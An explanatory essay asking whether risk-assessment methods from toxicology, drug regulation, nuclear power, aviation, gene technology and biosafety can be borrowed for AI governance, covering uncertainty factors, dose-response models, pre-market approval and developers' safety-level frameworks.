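# Can analogies with toxicology and other hazardous technologies justify borrowing their risk-assessment methods for AI?

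## How toxicologists assess risk, and what could be borrowed

Risk assessment means estimating how likely something is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Separate traditions have developed for chemicals, medicines, dangerous microbes, nuclear reactors and aircraft, each with its own tests and regulators. People who work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how companies develop and release artificial intelligence, often look to these traditions for methods, and some compare AI directly with toxic substances.

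The usual justification for assessing AI with methods from toxicology is a conceptual analogy, a similarity in the structure of two problems whose materials and mechanisms may have nothing in common. An AI model is software, so it has no molecular structure, does not accumulate in the body, and cannot be fed to laboratory animals. But the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that AI policy is now in much the same position as US chemical regulation in the 1970s, when regulators had to judge hundreds of chemicals, many already in common use, with little data and no agreed methods.

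Whether that likeness is enough depends on what one wants to borrow from the source field, the field that supplies the method or lesson. Borrowing a number from toxicology requires far more similarity than borrowing a word, which requires very little. The procedure toxicologists use helps explain why.

### The four steps

The standard scheme comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Congress asked for a study of how US agencies estimated risk after they had spent a decade in bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. The committee concluded that the basic problem was a lack of knowledge. Fewer than 30 agents had a definite link with cancer in humans, while some 1,500 reportedly caused it in animals, and researchers had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances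 for it. The committee therefore set out a sequence of steps for reasoning without the missing data.

The first step is hazard identification, in which assessors decide whether a substance can cause harm. If it can, it is a hazard, even if no one is ever exposed to it. Studies of exposed people are the most convincing evidence but the hardest to get, so assessors mostly rely on animal experiments, supported by quick laboratory tests on cells and any resemblance between the molecule and known carcinogens. If they find no evidence that the substance is a hazard, the assessment can stop there.

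Dose-response assessment relates the amount received to the frequency or severity of the harm. It usually requires extrapolating from animals to people and from high laboratory doses to the low doses of ordinary life. Exposure assessment estimates who actually comes into contact with the substance, by what route, how much, how often and for how long. The committee gave the example of a solvent with a toxic vapour, which one person uses outdoors and another uses in a small, badly ventilated room. The hazard and the dose-response relation are the same for both, but the risk is quite different. Risk characterisation, which according to the committee requires no new science, combines the dose-response and exposure estimates to state how much harm to expect and how uncertain that estimate is.

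The committee separated all of this from risk management, the choice of what to do about the risk. Managers weigh the assessors' estimate against cost, engineering and politics, and must make value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable. Without this separation, an agency can pick assumptions that make a substance look dangerous or safe, depending on whether it wants to regulate it, and present its decision as a scientific finding.

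The committee wanted a conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, but it rejected the proposal to move assessment into a separate organisation, arguing that assessors and managers need to talk to each other and that reorganising offices produces no new knowledge. It also recognised that assessment itself involves policy choices. It counted 25 points in hazard identification, and 13 more in dose-response assessment, at which an assessor has to choose how to proceed, often among several scientifically defensible options. For example, an assessor must decide whether to count benign tumours the same as malignant ones, and whether to base the estimate on the most sensitive strain of rat. An assessor who picks the cautious option every time will end up with a much higher estimate of risk than a colleague who does not, even though both have done respectable science. The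 committee recommended that agencies settle such choices in advance, in written guidelines that still left room for unusual evidence.

### One chemical from start to finish

Suppose toxicologists give groups of rats different daily doses of a chemical over most of their lives, and the highest dose that does no detectable harm is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They call this the no-observed-adverse-effect level. To set a limit for people, they divide it by an uncertainty factor, which is normally 100 for a sound long-term animal study. The 100 is the product of two factors of 10, one in case humans are more sensitive than rats and one because some humans are more sensitive than others.

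$$\frac{10 \text{ mg/kg per day}}{10 \times 10} = 0.1 \text{ mg/kg per day}$$

For an adult who weighs 70 kg, the limit is 7 mg a day. If exposure assessors find that such an adult takes in 2 mg a day from food and water together, the intake is less than a third of the limit and there is little need for concern. Toxicologists can also make this comparison by dividing the dose that left the rats unharmed by the intake, which gives a ratio called the margin of exposure. An intake of 2 mg a day is about 0.029 mg/kg, so the margin is 350. Toxicologists want the margin to be at least as large as the uncertainty factor, and 350 is well above the factor of 100 used here.

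The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls a limit of this kind a reference dose, and real ones look much like the invented one. Columbia University gives the example of methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. Mice showed no liver damage at roughly 6 mg/kg a day, and dividing that dose by the same 100 gives a reference dose of 0.06 mg/kg a day.

EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) says that the original choice of safety factors in the 1950s, including the 100, appears to have been "rather arbitrary", although later analyses of data gave it theoretical and some experimental support. The agency replaced the term "safety factor" with "uncertainty factor" because "safety" suggested that nobody exposed below the limit runs any risk. Most toxicologists regard the limit as an estimate, uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, and slightly exceeding it does not mean that someone has been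 poisoned.

The factor also grows as the evidence gets worse. In the agency's worked example, rats receive an invented chemical for only 90 days, and 5 mg/kg does them no harm. Because the study is short, the assessors multiply the factor by another 10, to 1,000. They then lower it to 800 because the study used an unusually large number of animals, which gives a limit of about 0.006 mg/kg. If the study had found no harmless dose, and the lowest harmful dose tested had been 25 mg/kg, they would have multiplied the factor by yet another 10, and the limit would have been about 0.003 mg/kg. The chemical is the same in both cases, and the second limit is lower only because the assessors know less. This gives a manufacturer some reason to pay for better studies.

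However, the incentive is sometimes reversed. A small study is less likely than a large one to detect a weak effect, so a dose that would harm a few animals in a thousand can appear harmless in a group of twenty. Other things being equal, a weaker experiment then produces a looser limit, unless someone notices and enlarges the factor to compensate.

A risk manager still has to set the legal limit, which need not be 7 mg, under whichever statute applies. The Clean Water Act calls for an ample margin of safety, while the Safe Drinking Water Act calls for protection as far as feasible, so one reference dose can properly support several different legal limits.

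### Thresholds and straight lines

The calculation above assumes there is some dose below which nothing happens, which toxicologists call a threshold model. This is reasonable for most kinds of poisoning, because an organ has many cells doing the same job, the body repairs and compensates, and a chemical has to overwhelm these defences before the person falls ill.

Cancer risk is harder to assess because there may be no safe dose above zero: if a few molecular events in a single cell can start a tumour, even a tiny dose carries some small probability of starting one. Regulators have often assumed this for carcinogens. The simplest version is the linear no-threshold model, in which risk is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. Radiation protection is based on this model. NHMRC's *Estimation of risk from low-level radiation*,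 part of Australia's drinking water guidelines, uses it to estimate the risk to people who drink water containing traces of radioactive material, extrapolating from effects at doses orders of magnitude higher.

To see what hangs on the choice, go back to the chemical in the example and suppose the worry is cancer. No rat developed a tumour at 10 mg/kg. But if there were 50 rats in the group, that result is compatible with a true risk of up to about 6 percent. (With no cases among *n* animals, the upper 95 percent confidence limit is roughly 3/*n*.) Under a threshold model, a person who takes in 2 mg a day is below the threshold and the added risk is zero. Under a linear model that starts from the 6 percent, it is

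$$0.06 \times \frac{0.029}{10} \approx 0.00017$$

or about 1 in 6,000. To bring it down to one in a million, the person would have to take in no more than about 0.012 mg a day, which is 600 times less than the 7 mg limit. This is a rough calculation with a pessimistic starting point, and it ignores the conversion of doses between rats and people, where the choice of method can by itself change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35. Still, the gap between the two limits comes from a single experiment and two assumptions about the shape of a curve.

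Models without a threshold can also give very different results. The National Research Council cites a study in which analysts fitted three standard curves to data on a carcinogenic nitrosamine to calculate the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold range.

More data would help less than one might expect. The largest experiment on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 percent, whereas regulators often care about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The results at first seemed to show a threshold for bladder cancer, but when analysts replotted them on a finer scale, tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses. Several curves will usually fit the observed points about equally well but diverge at the low doses people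 are exposed to. The choice between them depends on biological plausibility and, beyond that, on a judgment about how cautious to be, which is why regulators, industry and governments still dispute these assumptions.

### How developers assess AI models now

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, are assessed differently. Before release, and sometimes during training, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation may be a set of questions about virology, a simulated break-in to a computer network, or a trial in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Government institutes and independent testers also run some evaluations. Leading developers have published frameworks that name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits to further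 safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give substantial help to a person with little training who wants to make a biological weapon. When a model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer is supposed to add protections, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting who has access, or guarding its files more closely. In the Red Book's terms, most of this is hazard identification followed, with little in between, by risk management. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* also objects that when a developer declares a model fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how far the choice of evaluation method determined that conclusion.

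### Five things one might borrow

Arguments about whether AI is "like" a toxic chemical tend to go badly because people want different things from the comparison. It helps to separate five things that could be borrowed from toxicology: a vocabulary, a question or warning, a procedure, a default assumption and a number. Each requires more similarity between toxicology and AI than the one before it.

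Borrowing toxicology's vocabulary needs little justification. The distinction between hazard and exposure separates what a model can do from who can access it and how often, which is useful even if nothing else in toxicology applies. But words carry assumptions. Speaking of a "dose" of AI suggests that there is an amount to measure and that more of it does more harm, which may be false. The EPA had a similar problem with the term "safety factor".

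A question or warning borrowed from another field gives a reason to look for something but doesn't guarantee that it is there. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont saw that low doses of the synthetic chemicals now called PFAS seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. According to the same essay, the company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. That history is a reason to ask whether AI developers hold unpublished evidence of harm. The question is worth asking if AI companies are in a similar position, where they stand to make money from a product and control the data on its effects. If the suspicion is unfounded, some effort will have been wasted.

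Borrowing the procedure requires more. To run the four steps on an AI model, an assessor needs some counterpart to dose, a way to measure exposure, and tests whose results bear on how people will really use the model. However, the scheme already extends well beyond chemicals. *Risk Assessment Overview*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, reports that the National Academy of Sciences' definition of risk assessment covers hazardous activities as well as substances. The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* extended the framework from human health to ecosystems. When experts at a workshop looked at how the US Department of Agriculture screens foreign species before anyone introduces them, most agreed that the procedure was not risk assessment at all, but the National Academies committee counted it as hazard identification. On that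 generous reading, AI evaluations would probably qualify too, but then saying that AI "fits the framework" would mean little more than that somebody is checking whether it can do harm.

A default assumption is a rule that assessors apply where data are missing. Toxicologists assume that what harms laboratory mammals will also harm people unless there is evidence otherwise, and, for many carcinogens, that no dose is free of risk. Some defaults apply without anyone having chosen them. The National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023) repeats an earlier committee's criticism of the unstated assumption that a chemical without studies poses no risk. AI developers could make the same assumption about abilities that nobody has tested.

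A default assumption is used where evidence is missing, so borrowing one requires a reason to think that the unknown part of the new problem resembles the unknown part of the old one. When toxicologists first needed to assess chemical carcinogens, they drew heavily on work on radiation, including the assumption that risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose does. They justified this on the grounds that some chemicals, like radiation, cause mutations by acting directly on DNA, and so presumably cause cancer in a similar way. An advocate of applying a toxicological default to AI would need a comparably strong link between the two, which a general sense that both technologies are dangerous does not provide.

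Toxicology's numbers are the hardest part to borrow. The factor of 10 for species differences reflects how differently rats and people handle chemicals, and the factor of 10 for human variation reflects differences among people, so neither describes software. More basically, dividing a dose by 100 makes sense because milligrams have a true zero and equal units, but if a model answers 60 percent of the questions on a virology test, it is hard to say what 0.6 percent would be a safe level of. A developer could still borrow the toxicologists' procedure for setting a margin without using their number, by measuring how much more its models achieve in the hands of skilled users than in its own tests and basing the margin on that difference.

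Institutions can be borrowed too, though they do not fit neatly on this scale. US law requires makers of drugs and pesticides to submit a set battery of animal tests before selling their products. For most other chemicals, regulators work with whatever evidence exists. The toxicology is the same in both cases, but the rules differ on who must produce the evidence and whether sales must wait for it. So a proposal to license AI models before release, or to set up an independent scientific board like the one the National Research Council recommended for risk assessment methods, depends on whether there is an identifiable developer to hold responsible, a point before release at which a regulator can still refuse, and a test good enough to base the refusal on. It does not depend on AI models resembling chemicals.

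## The case for taking over methods from other hazardous fields

People who want to take over the methods of older fields argue that toxicologists, drug regulators and aviation engineers developed them for situations where a company makes money from a product that could do serious harm, and nobody yet knows how much or to whom. They think it hardly matters what the product is made of. The National Research Council's committee wrote its four steps for this situation, and some of its advice, such as settling awkward assumptions before looking at a particular case, has nothing to do with chemistry. People who hold this view can accept that AI is not a chemical, but they think anyone who raises this as an objection should say which step fails because of it.

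The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from a British research body that studies AI and society, sorts the harms of AI into four groups and gives a precedent for each. Radiation limits for nuclear workers address harm done while making a product, and drug approval addresses products that fail. Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions to guard against misuse. The British energy regulator runs schemes to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which products cause even when they work as intended. The institute concludes that governments already know a good deal about managing uncertain technologies, so the novelty of AI is a poor reason to wait. It accepts that AI has no perfect analogue and warns that the list is not a judgement of how well the measures work. This reservation is important because criminals still launder money despite the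 banks' checks.

None of the sectors in the briefing relies on companies' voluntary standards alone. Supervising them is also expensive. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority, for example, costs about £140 million a year and employs some 1,270 people. At the time of the briefing, the British government had committed a one-off £100 million over 18 months to an AI taskforce.

The other half of the argument is historical. Although drug makers had pledged to regulate themselves, in 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in an untested toxic solvent, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs before sale. Federal safety rules for dams came in 1978, after several had failed. Advocates of borrowing expect AI rules to come after disasters too unless governments act sooner, and they add that some AI disasters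 may be too large to learn from afterwards. But the history also suggests that acting sooner is harder, because a government would have to guess which AI failures to prevent, while Congress in 1938 was responding to one that had already happened.

### Four industries compared

Behrens and Özcan make the broadest comparison in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. They looked at nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation because these industries share some of AI's potential to do large, irreversible and poorly predictable harm to the public, including across borders, and have well-developed ways of managing it. They don't claim that any of these industries resembles AI in all its key features.

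The methods vary widely between fields. The US nuclear regulator requires operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core stays below 1 in 10,000 a year. (A fleet of 100 reactors at that limit would average one damaged core a century.) The British regulator relies much less on numbers. Operators submit a safety case, a structured argument that they have identified the hazards and reduced the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. In US aviation, the chance of a critical system failure must stay below one in a billion per flight hour. Food regulators set acceptable daily intakes for chemicals, which are much like the reference dose. Drug regulators largely judge case by case, weighing the benefit to patients against the side effects, and they can revise their decisions as reports come in.

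The four industries mainly share a division of labour. A public authority decides how much risk is acceptable, and the company has to prove, by procedures it did not invent, that its product or plant stays within that limit. All companies of the same type in a country follow the same rules. Inspectors return after the first approval, and in most of these industries the authority can withdraw a licence. International bodies agree on which hazards countries should control and leave much of the detail to national regulators.

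Behrens and Özcan found the roles reversed in AI. When they reviewed developers' safety frameworks in late October 2024, each company defined its own acceptable risk and chose its own tests, and governments could examine models only if the developers let them. The resulting commitments were inconsistent. Anthropic had committed to halting both development and release of a model that could help someone with a basic science education create a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI had committed only to halting release, although someone could still steal an unreleased model. An outside group that was supposed to test OpenAI's o1 model during its assessment did not get enough time. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

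Because of this contrast, the International Center for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* recommends that countries agree on international risk thresholds, which are limits stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. It also calls for standard terminology and national AI regulators. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries have already joined AI developers and the EU's AI Office at the AI Action Summit to discuss what such thresholds could do.

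Behrens and Özcan chose these industries partly because they manage risk well, so the comparison can't show which of the shared features made the industries safe. Some features may even be results of that success, since a numerical limit for engine failures is easier to set after decades of recording them. The features are also not enough to ensure safety, as Behrens and Özcan's own example of Boeing shows. Aviation had all of them when two of the company's aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. Investigators found that Boeing had not shared critical information about the risks.

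Still, a large part of the proposal depends little on whether AI resembles nuclear reactors. Moving the decision about acceptable risk from companies to governments mainly requires that a government can identify the developers and compel them to comply. Numerical thresholds require much more, because nobody can tell whether a developer has met one unless someone can estimate how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe.

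### Approval before sale

Drug regulation is the most popular model. In May 2023 the AI researcher Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing that the top priority should be a safety review like the FDA's before AI systems come into wide use. In a US government consultation on AI accountability, 43 submissions mentioned the FDA as an inspiration. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, describes what FDA-style regulation would involve for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products.

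The FDA's process relies on staged testing. Each stage exposes more people than the last, and a drug maker may begin it only when the previous results give some reason to think the risk is tolerable. The company starts with laboratory and animal studies. It then gives the drug to fewer than 100 people for some months to learn about safety and dosage. Next, it tests the drug on as many as several hundred patients for up to two years to see whether it works and what side effects it has. A final phase of one to four years may involve 3,000 volunteers. The company and the agency agree in advance on the endpoints, the outcomes that will count as success or failure, so the company can't pick a flattering measure after seeing the data.

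Software can go through a similar process. The institute describes a hypothetical program that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to draw blood. Its makers run trials in 15 clinics with 50 patients each and aim to show 98 percent accuracy, which means the program can fail with at most 15 of the 750 patients. After approval, the FDA examines a sample of patient records every six months.

For foundation models, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that developers notify a regulator before large training runs and document the model and its data. The model would have to pass an approval gate before release, with third-party audits and perhaps a trial under restricted conditions. Uses in high-risk areas such as medicine might have to pass a second gate. After release, developers and the companies that build on the model would report incidents, including near misses, and would have to restrict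 or withdraw the model if it proved harmful.

The statistical case for monitoring after release is that trials can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 volunteers has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, by the same rule of thumb that applies to rats without tumours. A drug that millions of people take could then harm thousands of them, even if the trial was sound. Popular AI systems have hundreds of millions of users, so even thorough testing before release could miss harms that are rare per user but affect many people in total.

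Placing the burden of proof on the developer means that, by default, a product stays off the market when evidence is missing. This rule is easier to carry over to AI than the linear no-threshold model, which is a guess about biology, because the case for the rule doesn't depend on AI models harming people in the way that drugs do. The rule settles who bears the consequences when evidence is missing, and the case for choosing the developer is that the developer can produce the evidence most cheaply and otherwise has little reason to. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the institute that companies take an interest in educating the agency about their technology because they have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

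A drug maker also has to show that its product works. Congress added this requirement in 1962, and *FDA for AI* (2024), a memo from the American research institute AI Now that draws on a discussion among experts on medicines and AI, treats it as one of the best things to borrow. Every useful drug has side effects, so a regulator who knows only the harms can't say whether they are worth accepting. AI policy has concentrated on risk, and evidence of specific benefits is thin. But a drug trial has an agreed endpoint, whereas makers of general-purpose AI, as AI Now points out elsewhere, seldom make claims specific enough to test. A regulator could refuse to consider a product until its maker has made such a claim. This would work for software that finds veins, but it is hard to think of a claim that would cover a chatbot that drafts contracts, tutors children and debugs code.

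AI Now Institute also values the FDA for the knowledge it has produced. Companies study their drugs because they can't otherwise sell them, the agency runs its own analyses and publishes much of what it learns, and a field of expertise has developed as a result. Doctors and insurers can use the information to reject a drug that the agency approved too easily. AI has few such intermediaries, and the people an AI system affects often didn't choose it, as when a bank or an employer buys a system and uses it on applicants. Even so, the memo argues that documentation requirements alone would greatly improve on the present state of AI. They are also the least demanding part of the package, since almost any product can be documented.

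The two institutes disagree about where to require approval. Ada Lovelace wants it for the foundation model, because that is the most obvious point from which risks can spread. AI Now calls "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and thinks drug-style review fits finished applications best. Approving a general-purpose model would require anticipating all its possible harms, which may be impossible, so AI Now suggests looking instead at how financial regulators treat risks to the whole system. Each institute is probably right about some harms. Nobody can tell whether a diagnostic tool will disadvantage certain patients without knowing which hospital will use it and for what. But if a model can guide someone through making a weapon, reviewing its applications comes too late. Even a review of the model at the point of sale would come too late if thieves had copied it before release.

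The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that last difficulty in more general terms. Pre-approval works even for fairly versatile medical software because experts agree on how it could cause harm, and all of those harms begin when the product reaches consumers, where the FDA can intervene. Experts have not reached such agreement about foundation models. The institute also concedes that approval is expensive enough to favour large companies, and critics of drug-style approval raise further objections.

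One defect of the FDA's system would be especially easy to reproduce in AI regulation. A medical device can get a faster review if it resembles one already on the market. After several generations of such comparisons, the newest device may have little in common with the one regulators originally examined. AI developers release modified models every few months, so they would need a similar shortcut, and small, apparently harmless changes could add up to a model very different from the one that was tested.

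Adopting the whole drug model for AI means borrowing both a procedure, staged testing, and an institution. Borrowing staged testing requires a closer similarity between AI and drugs than borrowing the institution does, because results from a small, supervised stage have to predict something about the next, larger one.

### Learning how to test

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) examines how other fields developed good tests. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and several universities. They argue that static benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on which developers compare their models, are a poor guide to how well or how safely a system will perform in use, and they draw three lessons from medicine and transport.

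The first lesson is to measure what happens in real use. Aircraft makers simulate flights and drug makers test in stages before release, but both industries also collect reports afterwards. Reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. By contrast, as of December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

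Second, a good measure takes many revisions. Car safety efforts first focused on the driver, through lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. When deaths kept rising, attention moved to the car, and manufacturers had to achieve "crashworthiness". European regulators later widened the idea to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues describe how measures of AI-written code could be revised in the same way. A benchmark might show that the code runs, while monitoring shows that users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. Testers would then add a measure of readability.

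Their third lesson is that this work needs funding. In the early twentieth century Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, spent several years feeding suspect food ingredients to volunteers known as the Poison Squad, which took the resources of a single central agency. The US road safety agency, which tests cars and can have them recalled, estimated in 2015 that some 614,000 lives had been saved between 1960 and 2012, although it is not a neutral judge of its own field. Testing AI is becoming expensive too. Running one broad set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in access fees and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies waived their charges.

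Weidinger and colleagues also list features peculiar to generative AI: its makers leave its purpose open, the same input can produce different outputs, and people form relationships with it over months. These features don't weaken the case for borrowing much, because Weidinger and colleagues borrow a method for improving testing procedures rather than specific tests such as crash tests. The method works for anything whose failures leave evidence that testers can collect. It would miss harm that happens only once or that nobody reports, so it suits errors such as bad legal citations much better than catastrophes.

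### Chemical registration and gene technology

The closest thing to a toxicological model is a proposal in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (Dodds, 2020), a blog post that its author calls a thought experiment. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, whose principle is "no data, no market", a company must register a potentially hazardous chemical and supply a standard set of safety information before making or importing large amounts of it. Companies may have to test on animals if other evidence is lacking. To minimize these tests, the law encourages companies that register the same substance to share results and split the costs. Under a related scheme in US law, a later manufacturer pays the company that did the original tests, and an arbitrator can settle the price.

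Dodds suggests something similar for well-defined uses of AI such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. Companies would register their systems, test them by agreed protocols and document their safety. They would also pool data and costs, perhaps through an independent trust. After some years they might have to let others reuse their trained models, much as other manufacturers may eventually copy a medicine.

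To register AI systems, a regulator only needs to be able to say what counts as a system. Sharing results is harder for AI than for chemicals. One toxicity study can serve two companies that make benzene because their product is the same, but two companies' face recognition systems differ, so the error rate of one is little guide to the other's. The companies could still share the test itself, meaning the photographs, the scoring rules and the cost of collecting the photographs. Dodds expects even this to help only where several companies need similar data, which may not be often.

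Yusoff (2025), in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, makes a more ambitious case for Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 as a model for AI in health, from software that diagnoses disease to systems that set insurance prices. The Act bans making, breeding, supplying or possessing a genetically modified organism except through specified routes, which range from exemptions and notification for low-risk work to full licences. An independent regulator assesses the risks. At the time of writing, the Australian government was planning AI legislation similar to the EU's AI Act, under which providers of high-risk systems do much of the risk management themselves. Yusoff thinks Australia would do better to learn from its own two decades of regulating gene technology.

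Australia's gene technology law uses a process trigger, which means that it applies when an organism is modified by gene technology, whatever the result. Under a product trigger, a regulator lists dangerous characteristics and steps in when an organism has one of them. AI developers' capability thresholds are product triggers, so they depend on someone having thought of the dangerous ability and tested for it. With a process trigger, a regulator might assess every system that companies train for use in health, or every training run above a certain size. This would cover a lot of harmless work. Australian regulations deal with the same problem by excluding certain organisms, such as those that no longer show the modified traits.

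This again assumes by default that whatever the process produces needs assessment. The analogy is at least plausible, since neither a genetic engineer nor an AI developer can fully predict the properties of what they make. But Yusoff's model conflicts with the drug model over whether benefits count. Australian assessors of gene technology do not consider economic benefit or usefulness at any stage of risk analysis, while drug regulators approve dangerous medicines because they are useful. Anyone who proposes to borrow methods from hazardous fields therefore has to decide which field to borrow from. Ignoring the patients that a tumour-detection system would save seems hard to defend. The Australian rule may be easier to defend for a system that helps an insurer set prices, since the company will have no difficulty finding benefits.

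### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Australian law also distinguishes releasing a modified organism into the environment from working with it in a contained facility. Laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous agents. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and an open bench and ordinary hygiene are enough. Level 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus, requires an isolated part of the building, filtered air, and sealed cabinets or full-body suits. A laboratory should not work with an agent unless it has the right containment.

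Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew loosely on this for its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of commitments on when it would train and release more capable systems. The policy graded systems by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what a search engine could provide. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited extent. Each level came with security measures and conditions for release, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

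Anthropic kept the ladder of levels and the rule that danger determines containment, but it had to change much else. A microbiologist usually knows what is in a vial before opening it, whereas an AI developer finds out what a model can do only after making it, so the model's level depends on tests that may miss something. As Behrens and Özcan describe the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic committed to repeating its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation adjusted for better methods. The company was supposed to verify that a dangerous ability was absent, not just fail to observe it.

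The purpose of containment also changed. Laboratories keep microbes in, whereas Anthropic sells access to its models, so it needed safeguards on their use as well as protection against theft. Biologists know what a level 4 laboratory looks like, but Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before any of its models reached that level. Anthropic also graded its own models, and Behrens and Özcan found no independent body with the power to overrule it.

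The term "safety level" is borrowed. The ladder of levels is a procedure, and it makes sense only if dangerous abilities arrive in a rough order and testers can recognise them. The promise to pause is a default assumption that a developer will stop unless it can show its safeguards are adequate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a policy a developer can keep the vocabulary and much of the procedure, including grading its models and matching safeguards to the grades, but it no longer has to pause by default when safeguards are inadequate.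 That default was the part of the policy that most resembled laboratory practice, since a microbiologist without a level 4 facility can't justify growing Ebola virus by pointing out that another laboratory has already started.

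## The case for borrowing questions and warnings, but not procedures

Anthropic changed so much of the biosafety scheme to fit AI that the main contribution of the comparison with microbes may have been the question of whether the place that holds a dangerous thing is secure enough, given what the thing can do. Microbiologists had learned to ask this long before anyone trained a large AI model, and people can ask it about AI models without believing that they resemble microbes.

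Some people think that older fields such as nuclear power and toxicology can usually offer no more than concepts, questions and lessons from their mistakes. They expect AI to need its own methods. On this intermediate view, people can learn from an analogy even when the two technologies differ greatly, and sometimes because they differ.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Sophia Hatz, who works on peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for papers and policy reports in English that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending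 existing agreements or law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons systems.

A researcher who found nothing useful for AI policy in nuclear history would seldom have written a paper that met these conditions. The 43 works therefore show how people use the analogy when they think it is useful, but not how often they are right to think so.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology and the first attempts to govern it, international security, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country. A study in the first area follows the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed, with limited success at best. The philosopher Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that even security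 as tight as that at Los Alamos would leave an AI developer's rivals close behind. He advises against putting off safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because such a small lead would give the developer very little time to do it.

Critics object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop and inspectors can hardly detect. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that the works making the comparison use it in three ways that require only a little similarity.

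Hendrycks and colleagues borrow a concept from nuclear strategy. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. In their adaptation, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligent AI would have to expect rivals to attack its AI infrastructure. The borrowed concept also makes it easier to explain how the two cases differ. Each superpower knew that the other had missiles, but the threat of sabotage deters a state only if rivals can detect its AI project in time.

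They also take warnings, both from policies that failed and from successful ones that would not suit AI. And they use the past to widen the range of policies people will discuss. In the 1940s governments seriously considered giving up national control of atomic energy, so sounding extreme is a poor reason to ignore the idea of an international monopoly over key AI resources.

Hatz's examples of these uses come from early history and international politics. The works on domestic regulation mostly recommend adapting procedures, such as requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below set limits. She finds this group "quite optimistic". So part of her sample supports borrowing methods, which requires much closer similarity than her three uses do.

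### Two nuclear lessons

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Countries would hand over their nuclear technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Only the United States had the bomb at the time, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that a country behind in AI will not regard an agreement as fair if it locks in the leader's advantage. They contrast the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries.

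The analogy between 1946 and AI depends on governments' fear of permanent inferiority, not on the properties of uranium. It requires a similar political situation, in which one country is ahead, the technology could decide a conflict, and the rival doubts the leader's promises. A diplomat who thinks this describes the United States and China has a reason to check how the Chinese government would see any American proposal.

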